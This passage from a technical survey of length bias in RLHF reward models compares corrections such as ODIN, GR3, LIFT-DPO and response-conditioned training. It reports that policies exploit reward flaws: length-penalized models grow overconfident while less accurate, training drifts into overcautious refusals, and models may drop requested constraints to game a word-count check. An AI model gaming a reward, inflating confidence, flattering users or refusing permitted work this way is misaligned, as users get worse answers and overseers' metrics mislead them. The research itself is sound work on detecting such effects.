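Later researchers who re-ran ODIN got conflicting results. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found it better than an ordinary reward model at choosing the best of eight answers, with a length-controlled win rate of 71.4% against 68.3%. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) found that the ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary one and lost 31%. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) measured a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%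 for ODIN and 19.0% for an ordinary reward model. But their ODIN policy also did worse than the model they started from, so the re-run may have failed.

Bu and colleagues think that ODIN corrects too much, because people sometimes have good reason to want a longer answer. They therefore keep the length score and add a third output layer that reads only the request $x$ and decides how much length should count:

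$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + p(x)\cdot \ell(x,y)$$

They compared this method, ALBM, with ODIN and with Singhal and colleagues' approach of balancing lengths in the preference data. They trained all the reward models on comparisons of answers to questions, and the table shows their results on held-out pairs.

| Reward model | Right on all pairs | Wrong where annotators tended to favor the longer answer | Wrong on the other pairs |
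|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The uncorrected model mostly follows length, which makes it good on the first kind of pair and worse than guessing on the second. Balancing and ODIN do better on the second kind but worse on the first, and are less accurate overall. ALBM's accuracy on each kind falls between theirs and the uncorrected model's. Its overall gain over the uncorrected model is only one point, so the table is better evidence that the other two methods overcorrect than that ALBM solves the problem.

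### Fitting the curve

A fixed penalty per token is accurate only if the length bias grows linearly with token count. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training a small network to predict a reward model's score from the token count alone. The predicted score rises steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattens, and sometimes dips slightly. If the reward model adds 1.0 over the first 100 tokens and nothing afterwards, a penalty of 0.01 per token is right for a 100-token answer, but it subtracts 3.0 from a 300-token answer whose bias is only 1.0.

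Their method first trains an ordinary reward model, bias included, and then fits the small network to it. In the last stage the two take turns, eight steps at a time. The small network updates its estimate $\hat r$ of the length effect, and the reward model trains on the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty for any correlation with that estimate:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + |\rho(r, \hat r)|$$

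With Qwen2.5-7B as the base, the reward model's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where people chose the longer response, and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where they chose the shorter one. Overall accuracy barely changed (70.1% to 69.8%). Zhao and colleagues argue that the drop on the first set doesn't mean the model got worse at judging, since a model that always picked the longer response would score 100% on those pairs. That's fair, but it doesn't prove that the seven-point drop came only from losing this shortcut. They also grant that people may rightly prefer more detail, in which case a correlation of exactly zero is the wrong target.

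### Changing the training data

Kim and colleagues changed the reward model's training pairs, not its loss, so that it could learn to tell length and content apart. They started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the responses in two ways. One set of rewrites kept the meaning but changed the length, for example by adding or deleting filler. The other kept the length but changed the content, for example by replacing specific details with vague or wrong ones.

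The first set tests for length bias. Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B. If it prefers B once A has been cut to B's length without losing any meaning, its original preference probably depended on length. In 47% of the pairs, more than half of these rewrites reversed the preference. The sample contained only pairs where the longer response had won, so this isn't the rate for preference data in general. The reversed comparisons were then added to the training data, along with comparisons between an original response and a worse one of the same length. The labels for the reversed comparisons came from the reward model itself, so no person checked whether B was better than the shortened A.

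On human-labeled pairs where the preferred response was much shorter, accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, which is still about chance when choosing between two responses. On a general benchmark, the corrected model averaged 51%. The correction seems to have removed length bias from a weak reward model without making it much better at judging content.

### Rescaling rewards within a group

GR3, the method Li and colleagues propose, multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length, so a response can't make up for a poor answer by being short:

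$$\hat r(x, y_i) = r(x, y_i) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\text{len}(y_i)/\overline{\text{len}}}$$

Here $\overline{\text{len}}$ is the average length of the responses the policy has just written to the same request. With $\alpha$ at 0.33, the value they chose, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward, one twice as long keeps 60%, and one half as long keeps 86%. A wrong answer with a reward of 0 stays at 0 whatever its length. Each response is compared only with others to the same request, so a 10,000-token response to a hard problem isn't penalized more just because an easy problem takes 500.

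Multiplying only works if rewards are positive. A smaller factor would raise a long response's score of −2 by moving it closer to zero. For chat, Li and colleagues compare each score with that of a reference answer and convert the difference into a number between 0 and 1, which avoids the problem.

The value of $\alpha$ still matters. At 1.0 the policy mostly learned to be brief and improved little on the task. Li and colleagues therefore choose the largest $\alpha$ for which a response with the group's top reward and average length still scores at least the group's average:

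$$\frac{r_{\max}}{1+\alpha} \ge \text{mean}(\hat r)$$

They check this condition during a short trial at the start of training and require it to hold at least 99.9% of the time. Longer responses with the top reward can still fall below the average. The condition can fail when every response in a group earns the top reward, so they exclude those groups.

The strongest evidence for GR3 comes from mathematics, where grading doesn't depend on a judge's taste. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 57.1 using 11,079 tokens after training with ordinary GRPO, and 60.1 using 7,923 tokens after training with GR3. In programming, the larger of two models scored slightly lower with GR3 (41.6 against 42.4) but used about a third fewer tokens.

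For chat, the recent corrections all report shorter answers and better ones:

| Correction | Training | Length against the uncorrected reward | Quality against the uncorrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting length by request (Bu and colleagues) | PPO, Vicuna-7B | −13% | won 37% of comparisons, lost 28% |
| Fitted curve (Zhao and colleagues) | DPO, Qwen2.5-7B | −31% | length-controlled win rate 62.2%, up from 58.6% |
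| Rewritten data (Kim and colleagues) | PPO, OpenLLaMA-3B | −45% | length-controlled win rate 37.2%, up from 19.0% |
| GR3 (Li and colleagues) | GRPO, Qwen3-8B | −50% | Arena-Hard score 92.8, up from 90.6 |

All of these quality figures come from an LLM judge. Its overall verdicts don't show whether the shorter answers have become less accurate or more confidently worded.

### A correction that moved the problem

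Lamparth and colleagues tested for such side effects and found some. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, subtracting $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They did four runs each with $\lambda$ at 0, 4 and 8. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and on trivia questions (TriviaQA), where the model had to give its own answer and the probability that it was right.

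| | Before training | $\lambda$ = 0 | $\lambda$ = 4 | $\lambda$ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Trivia accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

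With the larger length penalty, answers were 17% shorter, but the model got far more trivia questions wrong and was slightly more confident about them. Training without the penalty did not cause these problems. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the correction worked.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Reward models give higher scores for several surface features, including length and a confident tone. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and the more confident answers that result also score higher for their tone. Training that used to make answers longer now makes them more confident.

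The experiment is stronger evidence of the harm than of this explanation. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growth in the gap between them comes from lower accuracy, and a length penalty that was too large might have the same effect. The researchers didn't test whether the reward depended more on confidence after the correction. Trivia accuracy also varied a lot between runs, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52 at the larger penalty, and the changes at the smaller one could be due to chance. Because they capped training responses at 256 tokens, the uncorrected model's responses had little room to grow, so the researchers measured the correction's harm in a setting where there was little to correct.

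Other work gives some evidence that models penalized for length exploit other flaws in the reward instead. When Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three other models using PPO with a length penalty, quality still declined late in training. They attributed this to overcautious refusals, which they showed with examples but didn't measure. Length also correlates with features other than confidence. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, and found that answers taking the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. Rewarding short answers could therefore favor flattery, though in Lamparth and colleagues' own training runs, the models gave in to a user's objections about as often as before.

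### Why a fixed test set can't settle it

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, such as RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can reliably distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere or overcorrecting for it. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set.

Their proof constructs four cases that look identical on the test set. A simplified version uses three features of a response (length, confidence and quality) and a reward model that adds them up. Only quality matters to the user, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the test set the three features are unrelated, so every score is the same in all four cases. The cases differ only in the model that the developer then trains.

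In the construction, training shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$, which plays the same role as in DPO. If $\beta$ is 1, each feature has a variance of 1, and length and quality have a correlation of 0.5 in the starting model's responses, then training on the uncorrected reward raises average quality by 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Without length in the reward, average quality rises by only 1, so the correction reduces the gain by 0.5.

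| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Effect of the correction on confidence | Effect on quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | bias removed |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | quality better, but confidence changed too |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | bias relocated |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrected |

The theorem shows that such cases exist but not that they are common. It also requires that the test responses not come from the starting model. If they do come from that model, a developer can estimate the outcome by giving more weight to the responses that training would favor. The estimate is poor, however, when training leads to responses that the starting model rarely writes.

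A second, more encouraging theorem shows that a developer can tell the four outcomes apart by training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then measuring true quality and every other relevant surface feature in both. The guarantee covers only the features the developer measures. True quality is also hard to measure for open-ended requests, so in practice developers rely on a judge or on a substitute such as trivia accuracy.

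To see whether the gap matters in practice, Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published corrections on five reward models, each of which picked the best of 64 answers. The first, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. Across all requests, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But within each request, where the reward model makes its choice, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three of the five reward models switched from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones. The correction had little effect on the chosen answers, whose length-controlled win rates against the uncorrected choices were between 48.2% and 51.2%, although one reward model's accuracy at school mathematics fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

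*One Bias After Another*, by a team that overlaps with Lamparth's, presents the second correction, which removes the direction in the reward model's internal state that corresponds to length. It improved the choices of four of the five reward models and worsened those of the other. ODIN, ALBM and the fitted curve all penalize a correlation calculated over a training batch, which mixes responses to different requests, so they could have the same blind spot as Huang and colleagues' method.

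### What thirty corrections reported

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 papers on corrections, most of them for length. For five papers, there is evidence that quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these it comes only from the re-test above. The five include the papers that introduced the length term in DPO and the balanced data, as well as the paper by Bu and colleagues, where the balanced data lowered quality although ALBM raised it. Another twelve, including those on ODIN, the product of experts, the fitted curve and the rewritten data, reported better quality after training or selection but too little about other features to rule out that the bias had moved to one of them. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate or measure the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. None of the 30 reported everything that the second theorem requires. The survey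 didn't include GR3.

The researchers recommend several checks, most of which a developer can run with existing tools:

- Use the corrected reward to train a policy briefly or pick the best of several answers, and measure the quality of the results with a judge that doesn't share the reward's criteria.
- Measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in those results, and preferably formatting and hedging too.
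- Calculate the correlation between score and length within each request, not only across all of them.
- Report how widely the scores spread before and after the correction. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling $\beta$.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families, and fit the correction on more than one source of preference data.
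- If quality falls, apply only part of the correction. If some fraction of it helps, the full correction was too strong. If none does, it removed something that users valued.

Supporters of length corrections have good answers to some of these objections. The training experiment used the crudest correction available, a length penalty whose strength nobody had tuned for quality. Most developers would have noticed the 15-point drop in trivia accuracy and lowered the penalty. GR3 is based on the observation that such penalties fail. An uncorrected reward would also fail the survey's standard, since nobody has certified that it is free of other biases, and it is known to produce answers twice as long. The lack of proof that corrections succeed doesn't show that they fail, and twelve of the papers did report better answers.

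The standard also, oddly, counts any change in another surface feature against a correction, even a welcome one. A correction that made answers both shorter and less overconfident would count as "contaminated", as in the second row of the table of four cases. Fixed test sets are still useful. In an experiment with ten reward models that Lamparth and colleagues cite, the rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and how well the resulting policy did was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. That is good enough to discard a bad reward model but not to establish that a correction has no side effects. The recommended checks seem worth doing, particularly the one for factual accuracy, because users can see that an answer is long but often can't tell that it is wrong.

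### A neutral reward and a stated limit

Even a perfect correction for length bias would not enforce the user's word limit, and none of these methods set out to do so. Suppose Responses A, B and C to the sky request form one GRPO group, with 190, 112 and 118 words, and a reward model scores their writing at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Their average length is 140 words. Using words in place of tokens and $\alpha$ = 0.33, GR3 multiplies the scores by 0.69, 0.79 and 0.78, which gives 0.62, 0.55 and 0.39. Response A still comes first, and training makes it more likely. Raising $\alpha$ above 0.87 would put B ahead of A, but it would do the same if the user had allowed 200 words or set no limit.

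A per-token penalty has the same defect, since it penalizes the 121st word as much as the 119th. ODIN and the product of experts discard the length score and keep only a judgement of the writing, which favors A. The reward model in ALBM adjusts the weight of length to the request, and with suitable training data it might learn to lower that weight when a user asks for brevity. But it has only one weight per request, which multiplies a score that training pushes to rise steadily with length. This weight can make a long answer less attractive, but it can't make 120 words acceptable and 121 a violation.

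## Training on explicit length limits

A model can learn that a 121-word response breaks a 120-word limit only if its training data includes requests that state limits. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan and colleagues at Meta give a more basic reason to use such data: most requests, like the one about Coco Gauff, have no right length until someone states one. Adding "The answer should be 300 words or less" sets a maximum, so a response padded past 300 words loses for a reason anyone can check.

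They also argue that correcting scores for length doesn't remove the ambiguity. When they changed only the length limit in the requests to one model, its length-controlled win rate (the AlpacaEval score that subtracts the estimated effect of length) ranged from 23% to 29%.

A stated maximum leaves some ambiguity about the right length. Responses of 60 and 290 words both satisfy "300 words or less", and a judge that favors length will still tend to score the 290-word response higher, so the limit restricts the bias but doesn't remove it. When users don't state a limit, a developer who knows how they will read or hear the answer can set one in the system prompt.

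### A test with a limit in every request

To find out whether models obey such limits, Yuan and colleagues built AlpacaEval-LI, where LI stands for "length-instructed". They took the 802 AlpacaEval requests that had no length limit and put the sentence "Answer the following instruction using N words or less" in front of each. N was the length of the shortest answer that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large had given to the original request. That answer also became the baseline that every tested model has to beat. If the three models explained why the sky is blue in 260, 190 and 140 words, the limit would be 140 words and the 140-word explanation would be the baseline. This makes the limit demanding but reachable. A smaller test, MT-Bench-LI, puts three different limits on each of 80 questions.

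A program first checks whether each response meets the length limit, and a GPT-4 judge compares those that do with the baseline. Yuan and colleagues show the judge the original request without the limit. This is sensible because the length has already been checked, and a judge given the limit might miscount and penalize a response that complied. However, the judge isn't told that the user wanted brevity, so it may still reward the fuller answer. The baseline is exactly as long as the limit allows, so no response that passes the check can be longer. Any bias toward longer responses therefore works against the model under test, which does best by using most of the words allowed.

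The 2024 models performed poorly. The last column of the table shows the win rate among responses that fit the length limit, calculated by dividing the overall win rate by the share of responses that fit.

| Model | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate among responses that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
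| Mistral Large | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote better than Llama 3 when it stayed within the limit, but it lost half its comparisons for going over it, before the judge saw them. Stating the limit did have some effect, since its answers to the original requests, which stated no limit, exceeded the same limits 77.1% of the time. A few of the remaining violations may come from the word counter, which counts "isn't" as two words.

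These figures are out of date. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Kimi-K2.6 and Gemma-4-31B kept every critique within a stated range of 50 to 150 words, while three older open models did so less than half the time.

### Turning one preference pair into two

Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning, or LIFT, makes training data out of ordinary preference pairs and needs no new labels. The procedure has four steps:

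1. Count the words in both responses, and skip the pair if the counts differ by fewer than ten.
2. Copy the pair and add a limit that both responses meet, namely the length of the longer one plus ten words. Keep the annotator's label.
3. Copy the pair again and add a limit drawn at random between the two lengths. Label the shorter response the winner, whatever the annotator chose.
4. Train with DPO on the original pairs and the copies together.

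Suppose an annotator who saw no limit preferred Response A, at 190 words, to Response C, at 118.

| Request | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no limit | A | the annotator's choice |
| "200 words or less" | A | both fit, so the annotator's choice stands |
| "150 words or less" | C | A is 40 words over |

The two responses are the same in all three rows, and the label changes only when the number in the request drops below 190. If the annotator had preferred C, C would win in all three rows.

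Yuan and colleagues started with 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. They skipped 223 pairs whose responses were similar in length and turned the other 2,977 into 5,954 copies. The winner was longer in 1,894 of the 2,977 pairs, so the third step should have reversed that many labels. The paper reports 1,083 reversals, which looks like a mistake, because 1,083 is the number of pairs in which the winner was already shorter.

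The copies with a generous limit are important because some of them count against a shortcut, which is to prefer the shorter response whenever a request mentions a limit. The shorter response wins in all 2,977 copies from the third step and in 1,083 of the generous copies, so a model that learned this shortcut would be right on 68% of the copies without using the number in the limit. Only the other 1,894 generous copies, in which the longer response wins, count against it.

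### What LIFT-DPO changed

The table compares the AlpacaEval-LI results of LIFT-DPO with those of DPO trained on the original pairs. For one model, it also includes Park, Rafailov and colleagues' version of DPO with a length term.

| Model | Training | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate among responses that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Base | DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 13% |
| Llama-2-70B-Base | DPO with a length term | 45.0% | 7.7% | 14% |
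| Llama-2-70B-Base | LIFT-DPO | 7.1% | 13.6% | 15% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 12% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | LIFT-DPO | 2.7% | 14.2% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | DPO | 58.1% | 5.0% | 12% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | LIFT-DPO | 6.1% | 11.1% | 12% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 7.1% | 25.1% | 27% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | LIFT-DPO | 3.1% | 25.6% | 26% |

Violations fell steeply wherever they had been common. The last column hardly changes, so most of the gain in win rate came from passing the gate more often, and the writing in the responses that passed was about as good as before. This is reasonable, since the method adds information about limits but not about quality.

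The trained models also seem to use the number in the request. Yuan and colleagues multiplied every limit by 0.9, then 0.8, and so on down to 0.1. The Llama-2-70B model trained with LIFT-DPO kept its violations under 10% throughout, although few of its training limits were below 50 words. With ordinary DPO, violations approached 100% at the tightest setting, and they rose similarly when DPO included a length term that ignores the requested number.

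A response can obey a length limit without being useful. When asked for help with handwriting in 20 words or less, the trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct replied, "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!" With a 40-word limit, it gave actual advice in 31 words, and with no limit it wrote 456 words. The 20-word reply doesn't raise the violation rate, so a developer also needs the judge's comparison.

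Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce preferred responses, was not enough to teach the models to follow length limits. After this stage and before DPO, Llama-2-70B-Base still broke 46.7% of limits and Llama-2-70B-Chat broke 50.5%, even though the training requests included the limits. All the responses used in this stage comply, so a model can learn to reproduce them without learning that the limit matters. DPO pairs a compliant response with one that breaks the limit on the same request.

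The evidence is mixed on whether LIFT-DPO harms answers to requests without limits, though Yuan and colleagues report that it doesn't. For Llama-2-70B-Chat they cite the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate, which rose from 12.6% to 12.9%, while the length-controlled rate fell from 23.3% to 20.5%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct they cite the length-controlled rate, which rose from 26.3% to 26.5%, while the ordinary rate fell from 25.8% to 22.7%. Both measures improved for Llama-2-70B-Base. The losses are small, but a developer should check for them.

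### Reward models that barely use the request

LIFT-DPO trains a policy directly, but a developer who uses a reward model needs that model to recognize when a response breaks a length limit. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, trained six ordinary reward models on OpenAssistant pairs, using small Qwen and Llama models, and examined how much the request affects their scores.

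They first replaced every request in the test set with the words "empty prompt". Accuracy was 56% to 64% with the real requests and 58% to 65% with the replacements. They then gave each pair of responses a request from another pair, with similar results. In 85% to 92% of cases, a reward model preferred the same response after the replacement as before. A model that ranked A above C for the blue-sky request would usually have done the same if the request had been for a bread recipe.

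This doesn't prove that the scores depend on length, since a fluent, well-organized response may look better than a clumsy one whatever the question. Other results from Cai and colleagues point to length more directly. Annotators preferred the longer response in 59.8% of the test pairs, so always picking the longer response would have been about as accurate as the reward models. Three of the reward models agreed with the annotators 88% to 96% of the time when the annotators' choice was longer by at least 100 words, but only 9% to 18% of the time when it was shorter by at least 100 words.

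To test length limits, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a response into two versions with the same meaning but different lengths, then added a limit that only one of them met. The six models picked the compliant version 49% to 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing. These scores may hide a strong preference for length, though, because the test appears to mix "or less" and "or more" limits, and a grader that always picked the longer version would be right only on the "or more" limits.

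Reward models learn length limits quickly when the training data include them. Cai and colleagues extended LIFT with "or more" limits to make LIFT-plus, then added several versions of it to the training data. Accuracy on limits rose to between 85% and 95%. One version contained limits but no real questions and worked about as well as the others, so a reward model can learn to check a limit without understanding the request.

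Cai and colleagues conclude that this training damages the models' judgement of content. They measured content judgement on pairs that GPT-4o had rewritten so that the better response was not usually the longer one, and volunteers agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time. The results on these pairs are less clear than the conclusion suggests. Accuracy fell from 59.0% to between 50.3% and 57.7% for the Llama base model, but it rose for the Llama model with instruction training. Across four models and three versions of the data, six of the twelve results were better than with ordinary training. The harm is more consistent on HH-RLHF, another preference dataset, from Anthropic. All three models lost accuracy on it, two of them by about five points.

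### Comparing two requests for one response

Their remedy keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but changes what it compares. Ordinary training fixes the request and compares two responses. The response-conditioned version fixes the response and compares two requests. Let $x$ be the original request, $y_w$ the response that annotators preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. Let $x^1$ be the same request with a limit that $y_w$ breaks, and $x^2$ the request with a limit that $y_l$ meets. The reward model should then satisfy

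$$P(x \succ x^1 \mid y_w) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x^1,y_w)\big), \qquad P(x^2 \succ x \mid y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x^2,y_l) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of these probabilities, with a weight $\lambda$ to balance them:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x^1,y_w)\big) - \lambda \log \sigma\big(r(x^2,y_l) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This example reuses A and C, with A as the annotators' choice, and sets the limit at "150 words or less" in both comparisons. A breaks the limit, so it should score lower when the request includes the limit than when it doesn't. C meets the limit, so it should score higher when the request includes it. The scores below are illustrative.

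| Response | Score, no limit | Score with the limit, before training | Score with the limit, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (190 words) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| C (118 words) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Before training, the limit makes no difference, so each probability is 50% and each comparison has a loss of 0.69. Afterwards, the probabilities are 77% for A and 65% for C, and the losses are 0.26 and 0.44. A still wins when there is no limit, and C wins when there is one. The response is the same on both sides of each comparison, so only the words of the request can explain the label, not the response's length, tone or quality.

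The model needs both comparisons. If it were trained only on A's, it could reduce the loss by lowering every score whenever a request mentions a limit, and if only on C's, by raising every score. Cai and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reward model on each alone. Its accuracy on limits was 37% with only A's and 34% with only C's, against 93% with both, and its accuracy on content fell from 72% to 59% and 52%, respectively.

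The loss still isn't a length gate, because it never compares A with C under the limit. C ends up ahead in the example only because A's drop of 1.2 and C's gain of 0.6 together exceed A's original lead of 1.0. If A had led by 2.0, it would have stayed ahead despite being 40 words over.

A model could also learn another shortcut, marking down good responses whenever a limit appears, because in the data the preferred response always breaks the limit and the rejected one always meets it. This shortcut wouldn't help on the test with two versions of one response, where the trained models do well, so they must have learned something about length.

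The same idea works for DPO, with one complication. DPO replaces the score with a ratio of probabilities, so holding the response fixed would require the probability of the request given the response, which a language model doesn't directly provide. By Bayes' rule, this equals the joint probability of the request and response divided by the probability of the response alone. The divisor cancels because both sides of the comparison share the same response. The joint probability includes the probability of the request itself, so the model is partly trained on text that the user writes. The two comparisons push this part in opposite directions, so it should largely cancel out.

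### The gains and a disputed comparison

Response-conditioned training improved reward models on both tests. The table gives accuracy and includes ODIN, which separates a quality score from a length score.

| Reward model | Content, ordinary | Content, ODIN | Content, response-conditioned | Limits, ordinary | Limits, LIFT-plus | Limits, response-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% | 51.8% | 86.5% | 84.6% |
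| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% | 52.9% | 84.0% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% | 49.0% | 95.2% | 93.3% |

The version that Cai and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 adds larger models. According to Papernotes, a website that summarizes conference papers, content accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.6% for Gemma-2-9B and from 65.6% to 81.7% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. With HH-RLHF as the training set, however, the gains were only three to six points, and the method matched ODIN for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

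Cai and colleagues also varied the limit on a fixed pair of responses, a check any developer could copy. The responses were 118 and 190 words long, and annotators preferred the shorter one. The limits were 98, 108, 118, 142, 166, 190, 200 and 210 words. At 98 and 108, neither response fits, so the gap in their scores should reflect quality alone. From 118 to 166, only the shorter one fits, so the gap should widen. From 190 upward, both fit, so the gap should return to its original size. Response-conditioned models showed this pattern. After LIFT-plus training, the gap widened but didn't return to its original size, so the limit still affected the scores when both responses met it.

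Models trained with DPO differed much more. The length limit in this test averaged about 180 words. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's responses beat those of its starting model.

| Starting model | Training | Within the limit | Average words | Beat the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | DPO | 13.6% | 424 | 35.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | LIFT-plus | 98.8% | 7 | 0.3% |
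| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | response-conditioned | 94.5% | 119 | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DPO | 89.7% | 137 | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LIFT-plus | 100% | 24 | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | response-conditioned | 100% | 108 | 50.8% |

A model that had learned to write as little as possible under any "or less" limit would probably give seven-word answers. But the LIFT-DPO models that Yuan and colleagues trained averaged 140 to 161 words on much the same requests, most likely because their training data was different. For three of the four reward models that can be compared, Cai and colleagues report the same accuracy on limits for LIFT-plus as for a version containing only reversed pairs. If the policies also trained on that version, their data had no examples in which a longer response won under an "or less" limit, so always writing less fit every such example. Yuan and colleagues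 also saved copies of the model during training, had a judge compare them, and stopped when the win rate fell, which would have caught a collapse like this one. The table is therefore good evidence against training on reversed pairs alone, but weak evidence against LIFT-DPO as its inventors designed it.

The judge in this comparison was also told to consider conciseness, which favors methods that shorten answers, but that can't account for the whole gain. On requests without a limit, the response-conditioned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct beat its starting model 64.3% of the time with answers averaging 205 words. DPO with a length term won 42.6% of the time with answers of similar length (216 words), and LIFT-plus won 47.9% with shorter ones.

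### Other kinds of limits, and other constraints

Both groups tested minimum lengths. When Yuan and colleagues applied LIFT to "at least N words" instructions, violations by Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 19.8% to 3.2%. Cai and colleagues' "or more" test is less informative because its minimums are the same fairly short lengths, which most models exceed anyway. Models trained with ordinary DPO already met 84% to almost 100% of them.

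Other wordings have been tested on a small scale. IFEval contains 22 requests with a maximum number of words and 22 with a maximum number of sentences, phrased in various ways. For the Llama-3-8B base model, violations of the word limits fell from 63.6% with DPO to 16.7% with LIFT-DPO, and violations of the sentence limits fell from 48.5% to 22.7%, although the training data had no sentence limits. For the instruct model, violations of the word limits fell only from 31.8% to 25.8%, which could be chance with 22 requests. Yuan and colleagues left ranges such as "100-300 words" and limits in characters for later work.

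Approximate and exact lengths need a different label. The gate in LIFT has only two outcomes, while a user who asks for "about 120 words" cares how far off the response is in either direction. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, trained on target lengths with a reward that falls in proportion to the miss:

$$R = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|\text{len}(y) - c|}{c}\right)$$

For a target $c$ of 120 words, Response A earns 0.42, B 0.93 and C 0.98. Like other scores based on distance from a target, this reward doesn't suit a limit such as "at most 120 words". Training also had the model practice counting the words in its own responses. Across four small models, scores on three length benchmarks rose by about 21 points on average, while general benchmark scores fell by 1.5. Models still struggled with exact lengths in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025).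 They hit the exact number at most 5% of the time with a plain instruction, and 15% to 43% of the time with a prompt that made them count down as they wrote.

Neither Yuan's group nor Cai's tested a length limit together with other constraints. Cai's group also applied response-conditioned training to formatting requirements, separately from length, and raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 79.4% to 84.2%. The sky request has five constraints, and LIFT's labels would treat only the length limit as decisive. If Response A and Response B formed a training pair with a limit of 120 words, B would win because it fits, even though it lacks the closing question that A has. The label would be the same if B also used bullet points and gave no example. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to save words by dropping whatever else the user asked for, which would improve a violation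 rate that counts only words.

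## Using constraint checks as a training reward

A policy that learns from labels based only on length may drop the closing question to save words. One remedy is to reward the whole checklist. Programs and an LLM judge can check every response the policy writes during training, and their verdicts become the reward, so nobody has to collect preference pairs. This is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers also use for mathematics and code.

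### From checklist to update

With GRPO, the policy writes a group of responses to one request, often 8 or 16. Programs check the verifiable constraints, and an LLM judge or a smaller model trained to grade checks the rest. A formula combines the results into one reward per response. GRPO then makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely.

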